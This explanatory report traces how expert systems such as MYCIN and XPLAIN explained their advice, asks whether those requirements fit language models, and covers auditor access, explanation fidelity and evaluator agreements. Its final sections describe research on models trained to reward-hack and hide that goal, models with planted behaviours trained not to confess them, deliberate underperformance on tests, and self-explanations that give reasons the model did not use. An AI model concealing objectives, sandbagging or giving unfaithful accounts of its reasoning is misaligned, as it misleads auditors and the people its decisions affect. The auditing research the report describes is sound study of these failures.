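The fourth bank would need far fewer tests if its programmers had written down the rules its model follows. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built programs called expert systems, which gave advice by applying written rules collected from specialists. They also worked out what a good explanation of this advice should contain, assuming that people could read the program's knowledge. A language model's knowledge is spread over learned weights, so an auditor who borrows their requirements has to check which still make sense.

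### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. To reach a goal, such as identifying an organism, it looked for if-then rules whose conclusions could meet that goal and treated each condition of those rules as a new goal. It asked the doctor for facts it could not infer from its rules.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show a consultation about an organism found in a patient's blood. In simplified form, three of the rules involved were:

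1. **Rule 27** indicated, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism was facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
2. **Rule 37:** if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8.
3. **Rule 3:** if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism matches a member of its family in a certain property, then it is that member, with a certainty of 0.9.

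MYCIN multiplied a rule's certainty by the certainty of its weakest condition. Here the weakest condition of Rule 37 was "facultative", at 0.8, so if the patient was infected outside hospital, the certainty for the family would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

To apply Rule 37, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, the program printed Rule 37 in English and separated the conditions it had already established from the one it still needed. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain and printed Rule 3, because the program needed the organism's family to identify the organism. HOW moved down the chain, so when the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism was facultative, it printed the conclusions of Rule 27. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

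MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and why any of them had failed. The rules were made from about 60 kinds of building block, each with an English template. MYCIN therefore generated its explanation from the same rule it had applied, so changing the rule also changed the explanation. The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developer Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and his colleagues realised that doctors could use an English version.

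### What the rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The program could print this rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule that recommended two drugs together without stating that they work better in combination.

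The rules also left out the strategy for applying them. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholism was number 535 and the one about steroids was number 543. A doctor would probably assume that there was a medical reason for this order, but a completely faithful explanation would have given only the rule numbers.

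In other cases, the order of the conditions did reflect a plan. The meningitis rules list the condition "the infection is meningitis" before "the type is bacterial", so the program went from the general diagnosis to the specific one. But this plan existed only in the order of the conditions, and MYCIN could not explain it.

These gaps correspond to different kinds of explanation. A trace explanation lists the steps that the program took, a strategic explanation gives the plan behind those steps, and a deep explanation gives the reasons in the subject itself for thinking that the steps are right. Clancey's analysis of the steroids rule contains all three:

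| Kind | Question it answers | Answer for the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which steps led to this conclusion? | The patient has bacterial meningitis and takes steroids, so Rule 543 suggests certain bacteria |
| Strategic | Why did the program consider this now? | After the common causes, it looks for unusual ones, which are more likely in a weakened patient |
| Deep | Why is the rule right? | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

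MYCIN could give only the trace.

### Adding strategy and reasons

Clancey ran into these limits when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. He then helped rebuild the rules as NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately from the medical knowledge. One of its strategic rules was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." This rule contained no medical knowledge, and a separate classification of diseases supplied the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. NEOMYCIN could therefore explain its strategy in general terms.

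Clancey wrote a program to explain the reasons behind MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related the rules to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

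However, doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. Some gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had followed. Clancey's later retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), calls such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct. They also don't describe the program's computation, since MYCIN would have applied the tetracycline rule the same way if the drug had been harmless.

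*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) tackled the same problem in a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. In 1979, Swartout recorded medical students and fellows using it. When one of them asked why the program was reducing the dose temporarily, Swartout had to explain himself that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could only list operations, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. Its programmers had used medical reasons when they wrote it, but the code worked without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

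His solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the digitalis program itself and recorded its reasons. As Swartout describes it, the process went roughly like this:

1. XPLAIN started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into smaller goals, including anticipating a toxic reaction.
2. For that goal, it used a general principle: if some finding makes a drug's harmful effects worse, give less of the drug to patients with that finding.
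3. It searched its medical facts for findings that fitted the principle. High calcium and low potassium both did, because each can cause a dangerous heart rhythm that too much digitalis can also cause.
4. It wrote code that checked for these findings, and kept a record of the goals and principles that had led to each piece of code.

If a doctor asked why the program had reduced the dose, XPLAIN could follow this record back to the effect of calcium on the heart. Clancey had reconstructed the reasons for MYCIN's rules after people wrote them, but XPLAIN used its reasons to produce the code, so its deep explanations were faithful to how the program was made.

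The Explainable Expert Systems framework (EES) turned this idea into a general toolkit. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) describes how developers explicitly wrote down the strategy, the facts and the definitions of terms. Software used this knowledge both to compile the system's rules and to produce explanations. The paper reports that developers had been slow to adopt such frameworks because the extra knowledge took work to write down and seemed unnecessary for solving the actual problem.

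### Explanations that depart from the trace

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that traces are far more useful to the engineers who maintain a system than to its users. A good explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result, so they treated explanation as a separate problem to solve after the expert system had finished.

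*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes how the prototype REX worked. The expert system produced clues about its reasoning, a filter selected some of them, and a separate program used its own store of knowledge to build an argument around them. The rationale was that people explain how they solved a problem in the same way, skipping many of the steps and sometimes adding arguments that played no part in finding the solution. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk) went further, with a tool that did not rely on the expert system's reasoning trace but reconstructed lines of reasoning that could justify a plan.

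Suppose a rule-based lending program refuses an application because of missed payments. A reconstructive explainer might add that the applicant has high debts, which is a sensible reason to refuse a loan but not one the program considered. A loan officer checking whether the refusal is reasonable may find this explanation better than the trace, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what led to the refusal. Barzilay and colleagues objected, more practically, that the explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning.

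Reconstructive explanation resembles the self-explanations of language models, which can also give good reasons that had no influence on the output. But unlike an ordinary language model, REX had a designed link between reasoning and explanation. Its developers could inspect the filter and see which clues got through.

### The requirements of 1991 and 1993

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set out nine requirements, based on studies of how people explain things and on their own work with EES:

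1. **Fidelity:** the explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning.
2. **Knowledge from multiple sources:** the system can draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of what it did.
3. **Naturalness:** explanations are coherent and follow the patterns people use, both individually and over a whole conversation.
4. **Responsiveness:** the system can answer follow-up questions and offer another explanation if the user is not satisfied.
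5. **Flexibility:** it has several ways to answer the same question.
6. **Sensitivity:** explanations take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the conversation so far.
7. **Extensibility:** developers can easily add new types of question and new ways of answering them.
8. **Portability:** the basic explanation strategies work in any subject, and developers can add special ones.
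9. **Adaptive capabilities:** the system improves its strategies through experience with users.

Moore and Paris illustrate their approach with a program that advised people on improving their Lisp code. It recommended replacing the command SETQ with SETF. To persuade the user, the explanation planner looked for a difference between the commands that affected how easy the code was to maintain, and found that SETF works with more kinds of variable. Its record of the user showed that he did not know the term "generalized variable", so it added a definition. Every fact in the text came from the knowledge base, so the system could adapt the explanation without inventing anything.

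In 1993 Swartout and Moore published a shorter list of five criteria in *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems*. Fidelity again came first. Understandability covered most of what the earlier list had called naturalness, responsiveness, flexibility and sensitivity. Sufficiency required the system to contain enough knowledge to answer users' questions, which overlaps with the requirement for multiple sources. The other two criteria were that explanations should not take much extra work to build into a system and should not slow it down. These were sensible additions, given how reluctant developers were to adopt EES. With a language model, however, most of the work is in checking explanations. The model can write one in seconds, but an auditor may need days to find out whether it is true.

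### Testing the nine requirements on a language model

The 1991 list mixes properties of a good explanation with advice on how to build a program that produces one. The properties apply to language models much better than the design advice does:

| Requirement | Result for a large language model | Reason, and what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Needs a new test | The explanation does not come from readable rules. Change the factor it names and check whether the output responds as it implies |
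| Knowledge from multiple sources | Loses its basis | The model has no separate stores of definitions, facts and methods |
| Naturalness | Carries over unchanged | People can judge whether the text is coherent, as before |
| Responsiveness | Carries over unchanged | The model can answer follow-up questions. Whether the answers are true is a matter of fidelity |
| Flexibility | Needs a new test | Two explanations of one decision may give conflicting reasons. Check whether both predict the same decisions on altered inputs |
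| Sensitivity | Needs a new test | A reader's opinions may affect the reasons as well as the wording. Describe different readers to the model and compare the factors it names |
| Extensibility | Loses its basis | There is no library of question types to extend. The model responds to any question, including ones it has no information to answer |
| Portability | Needs a new test | A model that explains itself accurately in one subject may not do so in another. Measure fidelity separately for each use |
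| Adaptive capabilities | Needs a new test | Learning from users' ratings can reward convincing explanations. Measure fidelity again after every update |

The portability requirement means something different for language models. Moore and Paris wanted explanation strategies that developers could reuse across systems, such as those that diagnosed faults in a space station and in local computer networks. Language models write explanations on any subject without developers preparing such strategies. But Mayne and colleagues found that the models' explanations were far more helpful for predicting answers about diabetes than answers to moral dilemmas, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence about others.

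### Why fidelity now has to be measured

Moore and Paris treated fidelity mainly as a matter of design. They required the system to produce its explanations "directly from the same knowledge sources used for problem solving". They rejected text that a programmer had written in advance, because the program might later change while the text stayed the same.

A bank's expert system in the 1980s might have contained the rule "if the credit history is under two years and the applicant has missed a payment, refuse". If the system applied that rule, its trace would print it. As long as the software that translated rules into English worked properly, nobody would need to test the system on altered applications to check that the explanation was accurate.

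A bank that uses a language model has no such rule to print. If the model writes that it refused a loan because of a short credit history, an auditor has to test this on altered applications. The result covers the applications tested and has an error rate, whereas MYCIN's design linked every explanation to the rule it had used. Circuits are the closest counterpart to a trace, but they cover only part of the computation, and researchers have to work out what each step means.

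The old guarantee was weaker than it may seem, because the program could print exactly the rule it had used and people could still misunderstand the terms in it. Clancey notes that a certainty factor in MYCIN's rules often mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a disease when choosing a treatment. A doctor who read "there is evidence" followed by 0.4 could mistake the number for a probability. The term "significance" came to mean both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination.

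Language models also reverse MYCIN's strengths and weaknesses. MYCIN could show which rule had led it to avoid tetracycline, but it could not explain why the drug is bad for children. A chatbot can readily explain the effect on teeth, which is the deep kind of explanation that was hardest for expert systems to produce. But it could write the same explanation whether or not the child's age affected its recommendation.

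### How fluency hides the gap

Explanations from expert systems were often visibly poor. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) reports that early traces were long-winded and repetitive, included internal operations such as arithmetic, and could not give a broad overview when a user wanted one. Gilbert thought accurate models of individual users were "a very long way from being realized". Language models can now adjust an explanation to a reader who describes herself in one sentence, and rephrase it as often as she likes.

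The gaps in MYCIN's poor explanations were at least obvious. A doctor who asked for the reason behind the tetracycline rule and got only the rule could see that the reason was missing. A language model fills such a gap with a fluent and often correct account of the medicine, so the reader has no reason to suspect one.

Gilbert's argument makes this more worrying. He argues that people usually ask for an explanation because something has surprised them and they cannot explain it themselves. The second bank's notice gives the applicant a reason she would expect from a lender, so she is no longer surprised and never asks the questions that might have revealed the role of her postcode.

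Answering follow-up questions can create the same false confidence. If the applicant objects that her credit history is long, an EES program would look for another answer in the same knowledge base. A language model might write that her missed payments were the main reason. The conversation would seem responsive, but she would have two accounts of one decision and could not tell whether either was true. Tailoring the explanation to her adds another risk, because a model that tends to agree with users may select reasons she is likely to accept. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but hardly any better at predicting its answers.

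An auditor should therefore not combine the nine requirements into one score. A language model could do very well on naturalness, responsiveness and sensitivity, and the average would hide a failure on fidelity.

### Keeping the questions

Even if the designs are out of date, the old frameworks may still be useful as lists of what users want to know. The best argument is that users' questions don't depend on how the program works. Swartout's medical users wanted to know how the program calculated a figure, why it recommended a reduction and what it meant by "stable". Scott and colleagues list others, including how a system used a piece of information, why it did not use another, and why it did not reach a certain decision. A rejected applicant could ask all of these questions about a language model.

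Many of these questions also lead directly to a test. An auditor would answer "How did the model use this item?" by changing the item, and "Why did the model not approve the loan?" with a counterfactual explanation. Without a list of such questions, an audit might cover only the one that a feature-attribution method answers.

Gilbert was sceptical of lists like this, because the same question can mean several things. He preferred to classify explanations by the kind of knowledge each answer comes from. His scheme distinguished, for example, knowledge about the particular case from knowledge about the subject, and facts about the world from facts about how the system works. "Why was I refused?" could be a request for the bank's lending policy, for the facts that counted against the applicant or for what the model did with them. An expert system could look up each of these answers in a known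 place. An auditor of a language model can still use the list to decide what to ask, but not to work out what evidence would answer the question.

### When the questions mislead

A stronger criticism is that the frameworks assume a system has explicit rules and goals. According to Clancey, MYCIN interpreted WHY as "In what rule does this goal appear, and what goal does the rule conclude ..." The program could answer because it had stored goals and rules. If an auditor asks a language model which rule it applied, the model can write one, but it may have invented that rule in response to the question. The auditor may then look for evidence of the rule and never consider that the model may instead be responding to many small cues that no rule summarises.

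Experience with experts supports this criticism. Doctors made good decisions without being able to justify their rules, so even human expertise does not always consist of reasons people can state. If doctors sometimes reconstructed their explanations afterward, we have less reason to expect a neat list of rules inside a network that nobody designed to have one.

But some networks do have intermediate steps that researchers can find and change. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, switched one from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So it would be wrong to reject all talk of steps. An auditor can treat a rule or a goal as a hypothesis, derive a prediction from it and test the prediction on the model. The vocabulary of expert systems misleads people only if they accept an explanation because it has the form they expected.

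### Building models that restore the guarantee

The remaining option is to change the models. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs argued for this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, on the grounds that ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, so nothing makes its internal variables correspond to ideas that people understand. People who apply interpretability methods after training may then be looking for a structure that isn't there. Swartout had a similar reason for recording explanations while XPLAIN wrote the program.

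Guide Labs defines faithfulness for a stated set of interventions, such as removing a word or weakening a concept. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores in the explanation predict what happens when somebody makes one of these interventions, within a stated margin of error.
- **Validity:** the intervention produces a situation that the model's training prepared it for.

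The company's model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. Just before the step that produces token scores, it passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts. The score (logit) for a token is then a simple sum:

score = contributions of all concepts + residual

The residual is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose a fifth bank uses such a model, and the score for "refuse" is 3.0. "Short credit history" contributes 1.2, "missed payments" 0.9, other concepts 0.1 and the residual 0.8. The concepts cover 2.2 of the 3.0, or about 73%. If the bank removes "short credit history", the score must fall by exactly 1.2, to 1.8. Probes and separately trained autoencoders don't come with this guarantee, because the model does not compute its output from them.

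Validity matters most for explanations that remove words from the input. An ordinary model may react to a deletion only because the text has become unusual. Steerling-8B addresses this problem because it learned by filling in masked tokens, so an application with masked words is a familiar kind of input.

Guide Labs adds three conditions for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The concepts must be part of the computation, their labels must describe them accurately, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction. Guide Labs acknowledges that a label can be incomplete even when the concept's contribution is exact. If the fifth bank's "short credit history" concept also carried information about the applicant's district, its contribution would still be 1.2, but the explanation would not show that the model used the district, which is much the same fault that MYCIN's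 "significance" had.

To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Guide Labs trained two types of language model with and without it, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. It reports that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Models trained with more computation also identified concepts more accurately and routed more of the prediction through them. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own figures, and an eight-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading commercial ones. The benchmark comparison also can't show how much interpretability reduced performance, because the models differed in their training too.

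The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. Preparing the data took much more work. The company divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag them. It condensed about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then used these to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens. With EES, developers had to write down extra knowledge by hand, and many found it too much trouble. Guide Labs automated that work, but the labels now depend on other models' annotations. In its quality checks, the company counted an annotation as successful if the concept was at least minimally present in the text. It also ran a separate study to check whether the concept names made sense to people.

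The guarantee covers less of the process than MYCIN's trace, which ran from the doctor's answers to the conclusion. Steerling-8B's concept scores explain only the last step, from concepts to output, and most of the network lies before it. If "missed payments" contributes 0.9, the score does not explain how the model came to assign that concept to this application. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

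The method for scoring input tokens is also limited because it removes only one token at a time. An item can make no difference when it alone changes, like the postcode at the third bank, and still determine the outcome of other applications. The bank therefore has to state which changes its explanation covers.

Most banks could not choose this option for a model they already use. The approach works best when developers apply it from the start of training, and Guide Labs says that adding it during fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees. For other models, an auditor still has to measure fidelity.

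## What access does an auditor need to check an explanation?

An auditor can only measure fidelity by comparing an explanation with something else. With nothing but a refusal notice, the auditor can compare it with the applicant's own records. Further access brings more claims within reach, as these statements about a loan refusal illustrate:

| Access | Claim the auditor can check | Claim the auditor cannot check |
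|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | "You missed three payments" (from the applicant's records) | "With a ten-year credit history you would have got the loan" |
| Inputs and outputs | "With a ten-year credit history you would have got the loan" | "Your postcode raised the probability of refusal from 80% to 90%", if the decision is the same either way |
| Output probabilities | The claim about 80% and 90% | "The activations reveal your district even without a postcode" |
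| Gradients and activations, without the ability to change them | The claim about the district, with a probe | "Disabling this attention head would reverse the refusal" |
| Weights | The claim about the attention head | "The model learned this from 500 past refusals" |
| Training data and development records, together with the weights | The claim about the 500 refusals, by repeating the fine-tuning without them | "This is the only way the model uses your district" |

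*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) groups these levels more coarsely. Black-box access lets auditors run the system on inputs they choose and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or certain activations. White-box access gives auditors the weights, activations and gradients, and lets them fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

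Outside-the-box access, such as access to a company's records, doesn't require access to the model's weights and is sometimes more useful. If a bank employee chose "short credit history" from a list of reasons because it sounded better than the real one, the bank's records may reveal this, but experiments on the model will not. An auditor with only black-box access can't separate the model from any filters around it, and so can't tell whether a refusal that the bank attributes to its model actually came from a filter.

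### When an auditor sees only past cases

Rejected applicants could pool their notices, perhaps through a consumer group. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how much such a group could learn. The auditor in the paper receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, but cannot choose the cases or look inside the model.

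In their framework, an explanation consists of a region of similar cases and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. For example, a bank might state that it refuses everyone who resembles the applicant in certain respects. They define two quantities:

local loss = share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree

explainability loss = share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ

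Here γ is the error the auditor will tolerate in one explanation, such as 10%. The auditor has to estimate the explainability loss, which requires other cases from the same regions.

Suppose a region covers applicants who resemble the rejected one on three items, and half of all applicants resemble her on each item, independently of the others. One applicant in eight then falls in the region, so the auditor needs about 800 cases to find 100 in the region. If the region depends on 20 items, only about one applicant in a million falls in it, and the auditor needs about 105 million cases to find 100. In any realistic sample, the rejected applicant would probably be the only one in her region. The rule matches her own decision, so nothing in the sample would contradict the explanation even if the bank had made it up.

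Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem affects every possible method of analysing the sample. Let λ be the share of cases in the smallest region. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is roughly 1/λ or more. They also describe a method that succeeds with about this many cases, leaving out constants and logarithms:

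1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

The auditor chooses ε₁ and ε₂, which set how much error is acceptable in the threshold γ and in the final estimate. The audit is feasible if the regions are large.

The impossibility result concerns the worst case, so its practical importance depends on how small the regions usually are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one case in a billion. They argue that explanations of images have similarly tiny regions, but they did not measure this. They accept that Anchors, a method that looks for large regions,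 can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns. The framework does not cover Shapley values because it is unclear which region they would apply to.

The result does not apply to an auditor who can choose the inputs. If the bank states the region, the auditor can create 400 realistic applications inside it and run the model on them. The auditor can then estimate the local loss to within about five percentage points, however rare applicants in that region are. The hard part is creating applications that resemble real ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with access to the full model or even the training data. They also stress that an explanation can pass this test and still mislead people in other ways.

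### Explanations between opposed parties

Even with much better access, an auditor may be unable to show that a bank gave the wrong explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. In a cooperative situation, such as developers debugging their own model, the people giving the explanation want it to be as informative as possible. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one she cannot contest.

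Companies can deliberately manipulate explanations, but the argument also applies to companies that use standard methods honestly. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data. On the well-known German credit dataset, which has 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. On diabetes data, two kinds of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. A bank could therefore choose one of two equally accurate models partly because its explanations are more convenient.

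Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner cannot prove that a bank picked the wrong one. They add that an examiner needs to query the model to check an explanation. In their view, an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for discrimination for example.

The best reply is that much of the ambiguity comes from vague claims. "Which factor mattered most?" has several defensible answers, as the third bank's loan showed, but "Would she have got the loan with a ten-year credit history and everything else unchanged?" has only one for a given model and decision threshold. A regulator or auditor can set the bank's choices beforehand, as with faithfulness measures.

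*ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to enforce such a choice without revealing the model. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one set of weights and explanation settings but keeps the weights secret. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company computed the explanation correctly from the committed model with the agreed method and reveals nothing else. But the company could still choose a convenient model before committing to it, and the proof doesn't show that the explanation addresses the right question.

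The claim that explanations become redundant is also too strong. Testing thousands of decisions for discrimination would not show whether one applicant's notice is true, and since the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment she has had a right to an explanation of her own case. Bordt and colleagues wrote before that judgment, but their advice is still sound for a supervisor, who should test more than the factors the bank has chosen to mention.

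### The case for access to the model's internals

Behavioural tests cannot show that a model never does something, so auditors cannot settle some claims through queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the chatbot does not adapt than any set of test conversations. However, a simple classifier could miss political information that the activations do contain.

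White-box access also makes failures easier to find, because auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that produce a bad output instead of guessing. An auditor could use the same kind of search to find applications where the bank's stated reason predicts the wrong decision. Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of methods. They did not compare auditors with different access to the same model, but a later experiment did.

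*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box tests give concrete evidence of how the system behaves, work for any type of model and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. For explanations, this depends largely on the claim being checked. Black-box access is enough to check what would have reversed a refusal, but not to check a supplier's statement that its model contains no information about the applicant's district.

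Developers worry that auditors could leak a model, which would expose trade secrets and might let criminals misuse it. Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements that reduce this risk:

- **Remote access:** the weights stay on the developer's servers, and auditors run their experiments through an interface. In one version, they write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and then submit them to be run on the real ones.
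- **Secure rooms:** auditors work with the full model at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors.
- **Legal duties:** auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

Remote access needs careful design because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some results. Evaluators also need their own safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Trade secrets are a weaker objection when a court or data protection authority does the checking, because the Court of Justice of the EU lets these bodies see material that may be withheld from the applicant.

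Cost is a harder problem. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner with limited resources could retrace the work of a large development team, even if the company disclosed everything. Developers can help by sharing their code and settings. According to Casper and colleagues, finding the right fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months of testing, which auditors would otherwise have to repeat. Auditors can also save money by starting with black-box tests and asking for the weights only if the claim concerns the model's internals.

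### What laws and companies now provide

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. Because the audit is about compliance, an explanation of the model's behaviour would matter mainly if the developer relied on it to show compliance.

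Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can do this to check compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention model weights or explanations of outputs.

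The deepest access now comes from voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's findings.

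Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Without knowing the architecture, an evaluator would struggle to check a claim that a certain attention head carries information about the district, because the head is part of that architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Depending on the evaluation, their access may include model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two of the projects come close to auditing explanations. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be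 detectable.

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of the September pledge. They are short pilots that limit which employees the evaluators can talk to, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo's terms do let it publish which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

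Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators and can change the terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

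None of these laws and commitments specifically requires anyone to check the reasons a model's users give to the people it affects. They apply to the companies that develop the models, whereas a loan applicant gets her notice from her bank. A bank that rents its model can let an auditor run the model on altered applications, but the supplier must agree before anyone can examine the weights.

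## What have interpretability findings about released models established?

Even if a supplier gives an auditor the weights, the auditor still needs to know whether methods that look inside a model find anything true that ordinary testing would have missed. This is hard to judge on a released model because nobody has a list of what there is to find. Researchers have therefore planted hidden behaviours in models and had others search for them.

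### The hidden objective

In an experiment that later studies built on, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

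So people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But the number of teams that succeeded does not show how much interpretability contributed, because Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need no access to activations. One of these, user persona sampling, makes the model write the user's next message, which may reveal what the model has learned to leave out of its own replies. Four teams and one model are also a small sample, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer.

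In a similar game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This is some indirect support for white-box access.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

To compare tools under equal conditions, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, whose search they could repeat as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

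The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one further tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
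| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with generated prompts | Makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Fixes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

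The three best tools work without access to activations, though they are not available in an ordinary chat window. They did better than chat alone only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts.

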